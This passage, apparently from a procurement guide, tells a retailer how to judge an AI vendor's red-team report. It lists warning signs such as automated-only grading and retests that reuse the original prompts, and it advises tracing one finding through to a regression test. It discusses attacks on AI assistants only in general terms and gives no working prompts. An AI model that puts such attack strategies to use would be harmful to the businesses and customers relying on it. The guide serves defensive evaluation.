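| The definition of success and a sample of replies that a person checked | An automated judge made every decision |
| Each serious finding, its repair and the retest | The report ends with a list of recommendations |
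| Results on new attacks and on honest requests that resemble attacks | The retest used only the original prompts |
| The weaknesses still open and the person who accepted the risk | The vendor says there are none |

The vendor can reasonably refuse to hand over working attack prompts, since a leak would help thieves, but it can describe the strategies behind them and show the evidence in a supervised meeting. It should also let the retailer run its own tests before signing, because no earlier exercise will have covered the retailer's refund policy.

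If time is short, the buyer can ask the vendor to trace one serious finding from the original conversation through the repair and retest to the regression test that now checks for its return. A vendor with a working programme should be able to do this in an afternoon.
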